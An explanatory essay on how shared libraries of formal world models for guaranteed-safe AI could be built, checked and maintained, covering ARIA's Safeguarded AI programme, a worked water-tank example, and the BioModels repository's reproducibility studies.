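# Shared libraries of formal world models: how they could be built, composed, checked and maintained

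## What a formal world-model component is

A formal world model is a mathematical description of how some part of the world behaves and responds to a system's actions, exact enough that people can prove statements about it. Engineers have long written such models for aircraft controllers and other machines where failure is expensive. More recently, AI safety researchers have proposed the same method for AI systems. Before a system acts, someone would prove that its actions stay within agreed limits, relative to a model of what those actions do. That model must cover everything relevant that the system can affect, which may include machinery, power networks, diseases and people. Writing all of it afresh for every project would be very expensive, which has led to interest in shared libraries similar to mathlib, the community library in which mathematicians keep machine-checked theorems. Each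 component of such a library would be a world model of one part, such as a pump, a disease process or a driver, that its makers publish for use inside larger models.

### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a safety guarantee from three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. The specification is a formal statement of what must or must not happen in that model. The verifier produces the guarantee, which is at best a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the model, and in weaker cases a bound on the probability of failure.

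Their formal definition of a world model is short. Given a current state and an action, the model returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and what the system will observe:

m : S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S))

Here S, A and O are the states, actions and observations, Δ means "probability distributions over" and 𝒫 means "sets of". One distribution is enough for a fair die. Nobody knows the right distribution for a person, so the model can use the outer 𝒫 to list several possible behaviours without giving them probabilities, which is called nondeterminism. The proof must then cover every listed behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend nondeterminism for human behaviour because they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate.

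Suppose a water tank holds 100 m³. A pump delivers 10 m³ an hour while it is on, and households draw between 4 and 8 m³ an hour. The operator is instructed to switch the pump on when the volume falls to 20 m³ and off when it rises to 90 m³, but may take up to 30 minutes to act. The specification is that the tank never runs dry or overflows. A verifier would have to establish whether the instructions meet the specification, given the tank, the pump, the households and the operator's delay.

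### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of getting a world model by how much safety each would give if it worked:

- Level 0: no world model. Assumptions about the world sit unstated in the training data and the code.
- Level 1: a trained simulator that works as a black box.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which its makers can test by checking that it gives enough credence to models that people wrote by hand.
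- Level 3: probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-made, that human experts in the field have audited in full.
- Level 4: models of real phenomena together with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: no world model again, this time because the specification holds in every possible world.

Level 5 is out of reach for most claims about physical outcomes. The tank overflows if the households stop drawing water and the operator falls asleep, so any proof that it won't overflow has to exclude some worlds, and those exclusions go in the model. A library of reusable components would therefore mostly hold models of levels 3 and 4. One guarantee can mix levels, with strong models for the engineered parts and weaker ones for the people around them. Even at level 4, physics doesn't settle everything. Dalrymple and colleagues note that whether a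 molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells, which have to come from data.

### Sound abstraction

A sound abstraction is a simpler model that allows every behaviour the more detailed model allows, and possibly others. A safety proof, which shows that nothing bad can happen, therefore carries over from the simpler model to the detailed one.

Suppose a modeller replaces the tank's exact volume with three bands: low (under 20 m³), middle (20 to 90) and high (over 90). With the pump on, a low tank can stay low for a while or rise into the middle band, so the three-band model has to permit both moves. If the modeller forgets the second, the model is unsound and its proofs can't be relied on for the real tank. Permitting both moves also makes some true statements unprovable. In the detailed model, the pump adds at least 2 m³ an hour more than demand removes, so a low tank with the pump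 running is back at 20 m³ within ten hours. This can't be proved in the three-band model, which permits a low tank to stay low forever with the pump running.

The formula compares two routes. Let f : X → ΔX be the detailed dynamics on the detailed states X, and g : A → ΔA the simple dynamics on the simple states (A now stands for abstract states, not actions). Let a : X → 𝒫A be the abstraction relation, which gives for each detailed state the simple states that may stand for it. The abstraction is sound if

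f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

where each side reads from left to right, the reverse of the usual school convention. On the left, take one detailed step and then translate the result into simple terms. On the right, translate first and then take one simple step. The sign ⪯ requires that whatever is possible by the first route is also possible by the second. Start the tank at 19.9 m³ with the pump on and a draw of 4 m³ an hour. Six minutes later it holds 20.5 m³, which translates to "middle". By the other route 19.9 translates to "low", so the simple model must permit a step from low to middle. (The tank has ranges where the formula has probabilities, but the test is the same.)

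Exact soundness is hard to achieve in a model learned from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a position paper, points instead to methods that learn a model with a measurable abstraction error. A guarantee proved on such a model would have to allow for that error.

### Verification and validation

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, makes the usual distinction between verification ("did I build the system right?") and validation ("did I build the right system?"). For world models, the second question is about accuracy. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world from the perspective of its intended uses. For the tank, verification means showing that the switching rule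 keeps the volume between 0 and 100 m³ if the four descriptions are true. Validation means putting a flow meter on the pump and finding out whether the households ever draw 9.

Machines are very good at checking the first kind of claim. A proof assistant is software, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, in which people write definitions and proofs. A small trusted program within it, called the kernel, checks every proof. Dalrymple and colleagues say a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for such a checker. People can therefore rely on a long machine-made proof without understanding it, as long as they understand the checker, the definitions and the statement that was proved.

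But a kernel works only on definitions and steps of inference. If the definition gives the pump 10 m³ an hour and the real pump has worn down to 7, the kernel still accepts the proof, even though the real tank drains on a day of heavy demand with the pump running. A better kernel would not fix this, because the real pump is not among its inputs. An author can put the condition into the theorem ("if the pump delivers at least 9.5 m³ an hour, then..."), and the kernel will check that the conclusion follows from it, but somebody still has to measure the pump to find out whether the condition holds.

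The two activities also end differently. Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues explain in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* that systems and software engineers expect a yes or a no from both, whereas modellers ask how well a model represents the world and generally keep asking. A library could mark a proof as checked, but it could not sensibly mark a model as accurate without stating for what purpose and over what range.

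The gap between a model that passes mechanical checks and one that is faithful can be wide. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models write formal models of nine small games, three times each. Of the 135 results, 134 passed a strict mechanical audit, which tests whether a model runs and whether its states, actions and probabilities are consistent. Only 28 of those 134 exactly matched the researchers' reference model, and the average agreement score was 0.366, where 1 is a perfect match. The most common fault was added structure. The other 106 models are not necessarily wrong, since the score also falls when a model merely divides the same game into finer or coarser states. The older Llama 3.3 70B matched exactly in 9 of 27 cases, while two strong language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, did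 so in 8 and 1, which may partly reflect differences in level of detail. The audit passed nearly every model, so it gave almost no information about which ones were faithful.

### What a published component would have to carry

The NASA standard grew out of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Blattnig and colleagues recount an episode from that flight that shows what happens when the people who rely on a model don't learn its limits. After the launch, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate how badly a piece of foam that had struck the shuttle might have damaged its heat tiles. The foam's estimated size was 400 times larger than the inputs used to validate Crater. The program predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted this, partly because Crater was known to overestimate damage, but it had done so in tests with small projectiles. The accident investigators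 found that the analysis's assumptions and their uncertainties were never fully communicated to the mission managers.

A stranger who imports a component is worse off than those engineers because they may never have spoken to anyone who built it. The component would have to come with at least the following.

A component has a **state, inputs and outputs**, each with units. If a pump component outputs 10 in cubic metres an hour and the tank it is wired to reads that as litres a second, the tank fills at 36 m³ an hour instead of 10. In its 2024 revision, NASA changed recording units from a recommendation to a requirement.

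The **dynamics** are the rule that gives the next state and the outputs. This rule may be an equation, a table of probabilities or a set of permitted behaviours.

A component makes **assumptions** about its surroundings, for example that the pump has power and that its inlet is under water. Its contract consists of these assumptions and what it guarantees when they hold. NASA asks for the reason behind each assumption and its consequences for the intended use.

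The **domain of validity** is the range of conditions in which the model has proved accurate enough. NASA distinguishes it from the model's limits, beyond which the model does not function at all. A model used outside its domain but within its limits, as Crater was, still returns numbers, but nobody knows how accurate they are.

A component represents **uncertainty**, which includes both variation in the thing being modelled and ignorance that more measurement would reduce. Probabilities suit variation, but a range or a set of candidate models is often a more honest way to represent ignorance.

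The **evidence** for a component includes its proofs, its measurements, and a record of where its data came from and how they were processed. It also includes known defects, and NASA now requires a record of each one from discovery to closure.

**Version**. NASA recommends, but does not require, a unique identifier for each update. A library of proofs would probably have to require one, because a theorem proved about one version of the pump may be false for the next.

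The standard calls for records that people read, but a formal library could express some of these entries as mathematics. If the domain of validity is a hypothesis of every theorem about the pump, anyone who applies a theorem must either prove that the hypothesis holds or assume it explicitly. The evidence is hard to formalize this way because it consists of facts about flow meters and test rigs.

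### The water tank as four components

In the tank example, V is the volume in m³, p and d are the inflow and the draw in m³ per hour, and s is the position of the pump's switch.

| Component | State | Inputs | Outputs | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | V | p, d | V | dV/dt = p − d, while V is between 0 and 100 |
| Pump | none | s | p | p = 10 when s is on, p = 0 when s is off |
| Demand | none | none | d | d takes any value from 4 to 8 and may change at any moment |
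| Operator | s, and the time since V reached a switching level | V | s | if V falls to 20 with s off, turns s on within 0.5 hours; if V rises to 90 with s on, turns s off within 0.5 hours; otherwise leaves s alone |

The volume starts somewhere between 20 and 90. Two of the four components are nondeterministic. Demand has a range but no average, and the operator has a deadline but no typical delay, so a proof must hold for the worst combination of demand and delay. Even this small model makes many assumptions, including that the tank does not leak, the pump reaches full flow at once, the gauge reads correctly and the operator never leaves the site for an afternoon. The specification, 0 < V < 100 at all times, appears in none of the four rows because it is a claim about the whole assembly, which can't be established by inspecting the components one at a time.

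### How model error weakens a guarantee

Suppose that somebody does prove the specification, over a horizon of n steps, and that the model is wrong at each step with probability at most ε. Dalrymple and colleagues give the confidence that remains. The real system meets the specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The proof covers every run in which the model is right at every step. If the model has been right so far, it is right at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε, so it is right for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this bound is about 0.37. If a step of the tank model is one minute, the proof guarantees its conclusion over just under 17 hours with probability at least about 37%.

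That figure is a lower bound. The true chance of staying safe may be far higher, because a draw of 8.2 m³ for one minute does no harm to a half-full tank, but the proof doesn't establish anything higher. The bound also requires ε to hold at each step whatever happened before. If we know only a separate error rate for each step, the bound drops to 1 − nε, which here is zero. To get a bound of 0.99 over the same 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about 0.00001, or one wrong minute in roughly 69 days. Only validation can establish such a low rate, and it would take a long run of measurements.

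Errors in different components add up, so the floor is lower for a model assembled from a library. If each of the tank's four components had its own error chance of 0.001 a minute, the floor over 1,000 minutes would be about 0.02. A component accurate enough for one small project may therefore be too inaccurate for an assembly of fifty. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest watching for signs that the model is wrong while the system runs, and deploying it only for short periods before verifying again. With a total error chance of 0.001 a minute, the floor over 60 minutes is 0.94. Over seventeen such periods in a row, it falls to about 0.36, unless the checks in between catch a model that has gone wrong.

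## The case for one formal library on a common mathematical language

The four components of the water tank fit together because one author wrote them all in the same notation. Real components would come from different trades. A hydraulic engineer might describe the pump with a differential equation, a statistician might describe demand with a probability distribution, and a programmer might describe the operator's instructions as a diagram of states and switches. The claim that the tank never runs dry involves all three, and none of their notations is well suited to stating it.

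One response is to build a single mathematical language that can express every such model, and to keep models, specifications and proofs together in one library. The main attempt is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is running from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed the programme and directed it until spring 2026, when Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, took over.

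### Arguments for a single language

Writing a model in a formal language forces its author to state assumptions that would otherwise stay in a simulator's code or an engineer's memory. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, argues that physical safety requires such a model. A specification that mentions only an AI system's inputs and outputs can express some useful properties, but harm happens in the system's surroundings, so the specification has to refer to a model of them. Every later proof relies on that model, so teams of people have to audit it, and the language has to be readable to them as well as to a proof checker.

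A common language should also save money. At present, a team that needs a model of a power network either writes its own or translates someone else's. Dalrymple's list of modelling languages to unify has about 17 entries, including ordinary and partial differential equations, Markov chains and structural causal models. Linking every pair directly would take 136 translators, each of which could introduce errors, while linking each language to a common one would take 17.

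Components could then come with proofs about them. Suppose the pump's manufacturer proves from a model that the pump delivers at least 9.5 m³ an hour if it has power, its inlet is under water and its wear is below some limit. An operator who imports the pump would only have to establish those conditions, without re-examining the model. The first two might follow from other components in the library, while the third needs an inspection. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that replaced Dalrymple's in May 2026, gives the examples of a regulator who accepts a vendor's safety case and a team that builds on another team's verified component. It adds that whoever receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) similarly describes verified modules built on one another, so that a proof about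 a large system can rely on the proofs of its parts.

Some safety questions also span several fields. Dalrymple mentions a lockdown that changes the demand on a power grid, and a vaccine project that changes the course of an epidemic. An epidemic model in one repository and a grid model in another can both be accurate and still leave out the lockdown's effect on demand.

Some of these arguments are stronger than others. Any formal language would make assumptions explicit, so that benefit doesn't require a common one. The savings depend on a component suiting its second user as well as its first. A user whose conditions fall outside the component's domain of validity, as happened with Crater, would need new measurements. The argument about reusing proofs is also uncertain, since Dalrymple's own list of open problems in 2024 included whether one can construct a safety proof for a whole system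 from the proofs of its components.

### The 2024 plan

Dalrymple's plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand the consequences of another AI system's actions well enough to keep it within agreed limits. A tooling track would build a language and platform for maintaining models of the real world and checking proofs about them. A machine-learning track would adapt frontier AI models to help write world models, find proofs and train controllers that a verifier can check. An applications track would use a gatekeeper in a real setting, such as balancing an electricity grid.

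Dalrymple didn't want to fix in advance what kinds of things the language could describe. He distinguished an ontology, which lists kinds of entities and their relationships, from a meta-ontology, which is a framework for writing many ontologies. Differential equations are one meta-ontology, and the Semantic Web, a scheme for linking data across websites, is another. He wanted the new language to be a meta-ontology that generalises as many of these as possible. It would place almost no restriction on the states a system can have, and its dynamics could combine probabilities with nondeterminism of the kind in the tank's demand component.

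The plan mainly required people to share the language. Dalrymple wanted open-source tooling, partly so that many parties could check proofs about each other's AI systems, but he let the application teams treat their domain models and libraries as private property. Under those terms, everyone could write grid models in one language without publishing any of them.

### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA had intended to give one non-profit organisation £18 million for the machine-learning track (ARIA, *Funded projects*). It cancelled the track in late 2025, shortly before the main phase was due to start. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, and that he would more likely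 than not have selected no team. ARIA redirected the £18 million to tooling, more than the £14.2 million it had offered earlier that year for the whole platform and its user interfaces (ARIA, 2025).

The applications track changed for a related reason. Its demonstrations in energy and other physical systems were meant to show the world a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to ARIA's programme web page, *Safeguarded AI*, this plan rested on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and rapid progress has since falsified that hypothesis. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on the gatekeeper approach has become less likely. ARIA let existing projects finish but dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment.

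Applications now begin with cybersecurity. Ammann points to HACMS, an earlier American military research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The obstacle was that the work of proof grew too fast as systems got larger, and she expects AI to reduce that work. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 to £3.5 million for teams that build verified defences and £2 to £3 million for a team that tries to break them.

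The programme has therefore postponed models of physics, energy and biology, which were once central to it. Ammann's thesis still lists grid dispatch, water operations, bioreactors and epidemics as possible applications to attempt as the programme's tools mature. This order makes sense because a firewall's surroundings consist largely of protocols and processors that people designed and documented, so a model of them needs much less validation than a model of a disease. But while a verified firewall would show that AI agents can produce large proofs against a formal specification, it would provide little evidence about whether anyone can write and maintain trustworthy components for pumps, patients or drivers.

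### The 2026 design

Ammann notes that today's proof software was designed for people. She expects fleets of AI agents to be the heaviest users of a future library, and she bases the design on that expectation.

Its foundation is a common substrate, the successor to Dalrymple's meta-ontology. Specialised languages would remain, but their designers would define them within the substrate so that models in different languages can refer to one another. Ammann rejects the simpler option of picking one existing language because it would limit in advance which applications the programme can reach. She is betting on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures combine, which treats both electronic circuits and the syntax trees of programs as diagrams. The substrate also has to express specifications, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and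 certificates, which are evidence that a system meets its specification.

Ammann compares the boldest version of this plan with Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970 and the SQL software built on it. Before Codd, a program generally had to follow the paths by which the machine stored the records. Codd proposed to present data as tables with a precise mathematical meaning, so that users could state what they wanted and the software would work out how to fetch it. Many programs could then share one database. Ammann hopes for a similar foundation for uncertain knowledge about the world. But although SQL gave companies a common way to write tables of customers, two companies' tables usually don't match, and a database will accept a wrong telephone number if the format is right. With a common language for world models, people would still have to agree on the content and check it against the world.

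Programmers usually store programs and proofs as text files. Ammann wants the library to store them, along with models and specifications, as structured objects whose parts a machine can look up. An AI agent could then find every component whose contract assumes a water temperature below 30 °C, and edit one of them without reading the rest.

Structure matters most when people change a model at the same time. Version control lets them work on separate copies, called branches, and merge the copies later. Suppose one engineer measures the tank's pump and lowers its rate from 10 to 8.5 m³ an hour, while another learns of new houses and raises the maximum demand from 8 to 9. Either edit alone is harmless because the pump still outpaces demand. The edits are on different lines, so the usual tools, which compare lines of text, merge them without reporting a conflict. In the merged model, the tank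 loses half a cubic metre an hour at peak demand even with the pump running. If the operator switches the pump on half an hour late, at 15.5 m³, the tank runs dry after 31 hours of such demand. In Ammann's design, the merge works on the model's objects, and the conflict report includes the constraint that the combined edits violate. The system would also preserve abandoned branches as a record of what people and agents had tried.

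The merge can catch this only if the library treats "the tank never runs dry" as a constraint. An ordinary database can refuse an entry that breaks a simple rule, such as a negative age. Ammann proposes extending this to theorems, so that the library can refuse a change that comes without a proof. Every theorem in the library is then true if the proof checker and its axioms are correct. The checking is incremental, so a new fact doesn't force the system to check everything again. Nobody could supply the proof for the merged tank model, because the specification is false there. As with any proof checker, the guarantee doesn't cover the numbers in the models.

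Each agent would work on its own copy of the library and exchange changes later, so many agents could try different proofs without waiting for one another. But two copies can each pass every proof check and still conflict when merged, as the two tank edits do. How often that would happen in a large library, and who would repair the result, are empirical questions.

Ammann expects that conventional proofs may often be impractical to find for systems that contain neural networks. She turns instead to certificates, which are hard to find but much easier to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases as the system runs, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Finding a suitable one proves that the system will stay near its resting point. An AI system could search for the certificate, and a small trusted program could check it. The library would store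 each certificate beside the model it concerns.

All of this leaves the specifications and assumptions as the main things to trust, and people still have to read them. Ammann plans interfaces that point out hidden assumptions and edge cases to those readers, and monitors that compare observations with the model while a system runs.

In fields such as climate, ecology and epidemiology, the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain, and Ammann writes that verification there may have to shift from correctness to consistency. She doesn't define the terms, but a natural reading is that a checker would establish whether the parts of a model agree with one another and with the recorded evidence, without certifying any action as safe. If one component of an epidemic model assumed that patients stay infectious for five days and another assumed eight, a consistency check could find the conflict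 but couldn't determine which figure is right. If both assumed eight and the truth were five, it would find nothing. Modellers could still use such checks to clean up large models, but the checks would fall well short of the 2024 plan, in which a proof would help to decide whether a machine may act.

### What exists as of October 2026

The programme's public output so far is mostly theory and tools. ARIA funded 22 theory projects and listed 7 of them as closed by August 2026. The mathematician John Baez, who knows many of the participants but is not involved, described a narrower plan in Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025). He wrote that integrating all the teams' formalisms would have been a huge job, and that the project now had three parts: software for programming with category theory, a general theory of systems made from smaller parts, and example applications. He expected a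 300-page account of the whole project by September 2026, though he warned that his summary might contain errors. In late September, ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed a "dissertation-length definition" of the languages as an intended output, but ARIA may not have updated the wording.

Several prototypes are further along. The Topos Institute demonstrated CatColab, its modelling software based on category theory, at a programme meeting in 2025 (*Safeguarded AI Meeting*, 2025). Ink & Switch, which hosts the programme's online notebook, also describes alifib, an experimental proof assistant in which the programs are diagrams. Several researchers are working on geolog, which Lynch (2026) describes in *An introduction to the geolog project* as having "ambitious goals and some controversial theses".

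Petrinaut, an open-source tool for modelling with Petri nets, is already in practical use. A Petri net represents a process as tokens that move between places when events occur. The programme uses an extended version in which tokens carry data that can change continuously, and events happen at random times. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed this version at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory in the early 2000s to estimate the probability of mid-air collisions. In September 2026 Ink & Switch published worked models of an industrial gas supplier, a truck fleet and a semiconductor plant.

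The gas model shows that even a plain net can expose a flaw in a policy. A customer's tank has room for 54 units of liquid nitrogen, and each delivery adds 12. One version of the supplier's policy is to reorder after every 8 units the customer draws. But nitrogen also boils off, so the tank can empty before the count reaches 8. The production line then stops, the customer draws nothing more, and nobody ever places another order. Later versions add travel times, a second gas and changing pressure. But the models illustrate the notation, and a real supplier could not import them as they stand. In the fullest model, for example, the supplier's plant fails every 90 hours on average, a rate the modellers exaggerated to make failures visible in simulation.

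These examples also raise the question of how general the common substrate needs to be. Ammann warns against tying the programme to one modelling language, yet its worked examples rely heavily on one. Dei Vilkinsons, who leads HASH, a company whose platform now uses Petrinaut, argues in the notebook from Ink & Switch that these nets are expressive enough for almost all cyber-physical systems. If so, much of engineering might need nothing more general, and the case for a wider substrate would have to rest on other fields. Climate modelling is a plausible candidate, because its models rest on partial differential equations, and Dalrymple's 2024 list left open whether the theory behind these nets extends to them.

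The nearest thing to a shared library of world models comes from SAILS, a supply-chain project that HASH leads with the University of Oxford (HASH, *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains*, 2025). According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains and built "a library and mathematical models of supply chain processes". ARIA doesn't state the library's size or terms of access, and Ammann's thesis, like Dalrymple's, allows application teams to keep such work private.

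None of these outputs is a public collection of components for physics, energy or biology. The programme's next awards are unlikely to produce one, because the call that ARIA opened on 4 September 2026 is for cybersecurity. Decisions on that call are due on 30 November.

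## The case for separate repositories joined by exchange formats

Biologists have shared world models for two decades without a common mathematical foundation. BioModels, a repository for models of living systems, opened in 2005. Its curators take models from published papers, put most of them into a standard file format, rerun them and release them for anyone to use. Other research communities run their own repositories, and models can move between them because many programs read the same formats.

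This suggests a cheaper plan than ARIA's. The people who can judge a field's models would keep them, and the fields would agree only on a format for exchanging them. Engineers already do something similar with Modelica, a language for component models, and the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), a standard for packaging models so that different simulation tools can run them together. Nuclear engineers also exchange reaction data in common formats.

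### Why leave models with their own fields

Specialists do most of the work that makes a model trustworthy. A biologist who reads the paper, for example, can often see that an equation for a protein lacks the term for its breakdown, which a proof checker can't detect. Ammann's common substrate would leave that work to specialists too, so the case for it depends on how much it would add to what they can already do with a shared file format.

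Contributing a model is also easier with an exchange format. The best-known one in this field is the Systems Biology Markup Language (SBML). An SBML file lists the substances in a model, the compartments that hold them, and the reactions between them, with their rates. Software then turns the list into differential equations. *Reproducibility in systems biology modelling* (Tiwari, Kananathan and colleagues, 2021) counts about 280 tools that support SBML. A biologist who already uses one of these tools can share a model without learning any new mathematics.

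Researchers in different fields also need to write down different things. A heart cell model mostly describes electrical currents through a membrane, which fit awkwardly into a list of reactions. Bioengineers in Auckland developed another format, CellML, which stores the equations themselves, grouped into components that other models can import. The Physiome Model Repository collects models in this format. CellML requires a unit for every variable, so software that follows the standard would convert the values if the pump and the tank used different units.

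Finally, a neutral format lets several teams write programs that run the same file. When two programs give different results, one of them has an error or the file is ambiguous, and somebody can look for the cause. Users of a library with a single built-in simulator could not make this comparison.

### One model's path through BioModels

Svenja Kemmer's model describes how liver cells respond to hepatocyte growth factor, a protein that stimulates them to multiply. It tracks 23 kinds of molecule and 26 reactions. *BioModels' model of the year 2024* (Malik Sheriff, Asari and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one of four winners of the BioModels repository's annual competition.

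Authors can upload files to BioModels in any format or programming language, though it recommends SBML or CellML. Each entry receives a permanent identifier that other papers can cite.

A curator compares the equations and parameter values in the model file with those in the paper and corrects the file where necessary. The curator then runs the model to try to reproduce a figure from the paper, such as a curve of a protein's activity after a dose of growth factor. Curation requires reproducing at least one figure. The Physiome repository offers a similar service.

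**Annotation.** One team may call a molecule "pMET" and another "MET_P". Curators attach identifiers from public databases, such as UniProt for proteins, so that people and software can tell that both names refer to the same thing. They follow MIRIAM, a 2005 set of rules on the minimum information a shared biochemical model should carry, including where the model came from and who encoded it.

**Release.** The model joins the "curated" branch of the repository, and later corrections become new versions while the old ones stay available.

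Anyone can now download the model, change it and build on it. Kemmer's team first fitted it to mouse cells and later extended it to human cells, which required a new calibration. One parameter, the activity of the growth factor's receptor when no growth factor is present, differed between patients and correlated with their recovery after surgery. The mouse model's structure could be reused for people, but reusing its parameter values would have taken the model outside its domain of validity.

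An SBML file contains the model but not the simulation experiment that produced a figure. Modellers created the Simulation Experiment Description Markup Language (SED-ML) to record which model to load, which values to change, how long to simulate and what to plot. Without such a file, a curator's choices are easily lost. In BioModels entry 836, the curator noted that two values, for "panic intensity" and "protection", came from "trial and error".

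### The test of 455 published models

Tiwari and colleagues used the BioModels curation process to find out how many published models work as described. Most of the team were from the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), which then ran BioModels. They examined 455 models from papers in 152 journals. All were systems of ordinary differential equations, which are relatively simple models that always give the same result for the same inputs.

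The curators typed the equations for 389 of the models into SBML from the papers. The authors had submitted the other 66 in SBML, and the curators checked these against the papers. They then ran each model in software other than the authors' own and compared the result with at least one of the paper's main figures, ignoring small deviations that did not affect the conclusion. If a model failed, they tried likely corrections and, if those didn't work, wrote to the authors where they could.

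| Outcome | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced directly from the paper | 233 | 51% |
| Reproduced after curators' corrections | 40 | 9% |
| Reproduced with the authors' help | 13 | 3% |
| Not reproduced | 169 | 37% |

The curators could identify the cause in 99 of the 169 failures. Parameter values were missing in 52, starting amounts were missing in 44 and the equations were inconsistent in 36, with some models having more than one fault. The repairs were often tiny edits, such as changing a minus sign to a plus, 0.01 to 0.001, or micromoles to nanomoles, which alters a concentration a thousandfold. The curators tried to contact authors about 90 models, and 27 replied. Authors often couldn't help because they had changed jobs, left research or died.

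The sample was not random, because funding, collaborations and the curators' interests determined which models they examined. The curators also tended to avoid papers that looked hopeless, so the true failure rate is probably higher. Some failures may be the curators' own mistakes, but Tiwari and colleagues reply that a scientist who only occasionally uses such models would hardly do better than a full-time curator.

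The results for the 66 models that came in SBML weaken the case for standardising formats and changing nothing else. The curators reproduced 37 of them (56%) directly, compared with 50% of the models they had encoded themselves. The format made little difference because a valid SBML file can still contain the wrong number. Manual work raised the overall share from 51% to 63%. Each model took about a week, so the whole study took the equivalent of nearly nine years of one person's work.

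Better documentation may help more than a format alone. Tiwari and colleagues devised an eight-point scorecard with criteria such as whether a paper lists its parameters and comes with annotated code. In a random subset of 110 models, the odds of reproduction were 4.6 times higher for models that scored at least 4. That estimate is very uncertain (1.7 to 12.4), and careful authors may be better both at documenting models and at getting equations right.

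The study also reported that BioModels kept failed models unlabelled in its "non-curated" branch, alongside models that nobody had examined yet. The team feared that a label might discourage authors from sharing and might be unfair if the curator had made the mistake. Without a label, though, the next user could spend another week on the same broken model. Modellers at a community meeting in 2020 recommended labelling the failures.

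### Rerunning the curated collection

*Verification and reproducible curation of the BioModels repository* (Smith, Malik-Sheriff and colleagues, 2025) retested all 1,073 curated entries as they stood in June 2024. A curator had once reproduced a figure for each entry, but there was no formal record of how. About half of the entries included SED-ML files that should have provided this record, but apparently nobody had ever run them. All except five handwritten files pointed to a model file called "model.xml" that did not exist.

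Smith and colleagues repaired or regenerated 476 of these files and wrote a simple standard experiment for another 579 models, which together covered every entry based on ordinary differential equations. They ran all 1,055 models on five simulators. For 932 of them (88%), at least two simulators gave the same result within a narrow tolerance. The standard experiments aren't meant to match any published figure, and the results for the other 476 models still need checking by hand against the published figures.

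The comparison exposed errors in individual simulators. For the first entry in the repository, Tellurium calculated negative concentrations, which are impossible, while COPASI gave sensible curves. Both had a setting called "absolute tolerance" with the same default value, but COPASI scaled it by the starting amount of each substance and Tellurium didn't. The developers changed Tellurium. After an early draft with much lower success rates circulated, other groups also fixed their software, and agreement rose. This is good evidence that comparing independent programs helps find errors in them.

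But users don't always run two simulators. Seven models in the repository contain delays, where the rate of a process depends on conditions some time earlier. None of the five simulators supports delays, yet two of them produce output for these models. Their results differ from each other, and neither is what the modellers intended. Someone who ran only one of the two would get no warning that its output was wrong.

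### What curation leaves open

Smith and colleagues state that their checks are for verification and do not test whether a model is faithful to the organism. Validation would require the original biological data, which the curation process does not collect.

Marcel Mohr's model, another of the prize winners, predicts how drugs change the electrical activity of rabbit heart fibres, so that drug companies can find dangerous compounds early. Its makers compared it with about 588 laboratory experiments on some 560 compounds, and it reproduced 80% of the outcomes, more than some far more complex models. It is a useful screening tool with an unusually clear record of its accuracy. But it is wrong about one experiment in five even though it is fully curated, and curation alone would not have shown users how often it is right.

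A curator who repairs a model by trying different values until the published curve reappears is fitting the model to the paper. If a mistake in the original code shaped the curve, the repaired model will reproduce the mistake. Matching one figure also tests the model under only one set of conditions.

Joining two curated models can require removing duplicate reactions as well as matching names. Both models may include the reaction that breaks down a particular protein, because each was built to be complete on its own. If both copies stay, the protein breaks down twice as fast in the merged model. Annotations make the overlap easier to find, but a person still has to decide which copy to keep.

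These models also serve a different purpose from the components in a safety proof. They typically have a single best-fitting value for each parameter, while a proof about patients would need a range wide enough to include every patient. A curated model could be the starting point for a level 3 component in the ranking by Dalrymple and colleagues, but experts would still have to audit the biology.

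### Size, hosting and money

In late 2025, BioModels listed 1,096 curated models, 1,666 non-curated ones and 833 automatically generated ones. The curated branch grew from 150 models in 2008 by an average of about 58 a year until June 2024, then gained only 23 in roughly sixteen months. An interruption to submissions during a change of host may explain part of the slowdown.

*SBMLtoOdin and Menelmacar* (2025) reports that BioModels averaged more than 23,000 visitors a month in 2018, but that reusing a model usually takes considerable skill in modelling and programming. T.J. Sego of the University of Florida told UF Health, the university's medical centre, that his laboratory looks in BioModels before it develops a new model. His colleague Reinhard Laubenbacher compared the goal to aircraft design, where engineers connect standard models of every component. He expects medicine to take another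 10 to 15 years to reach that point.

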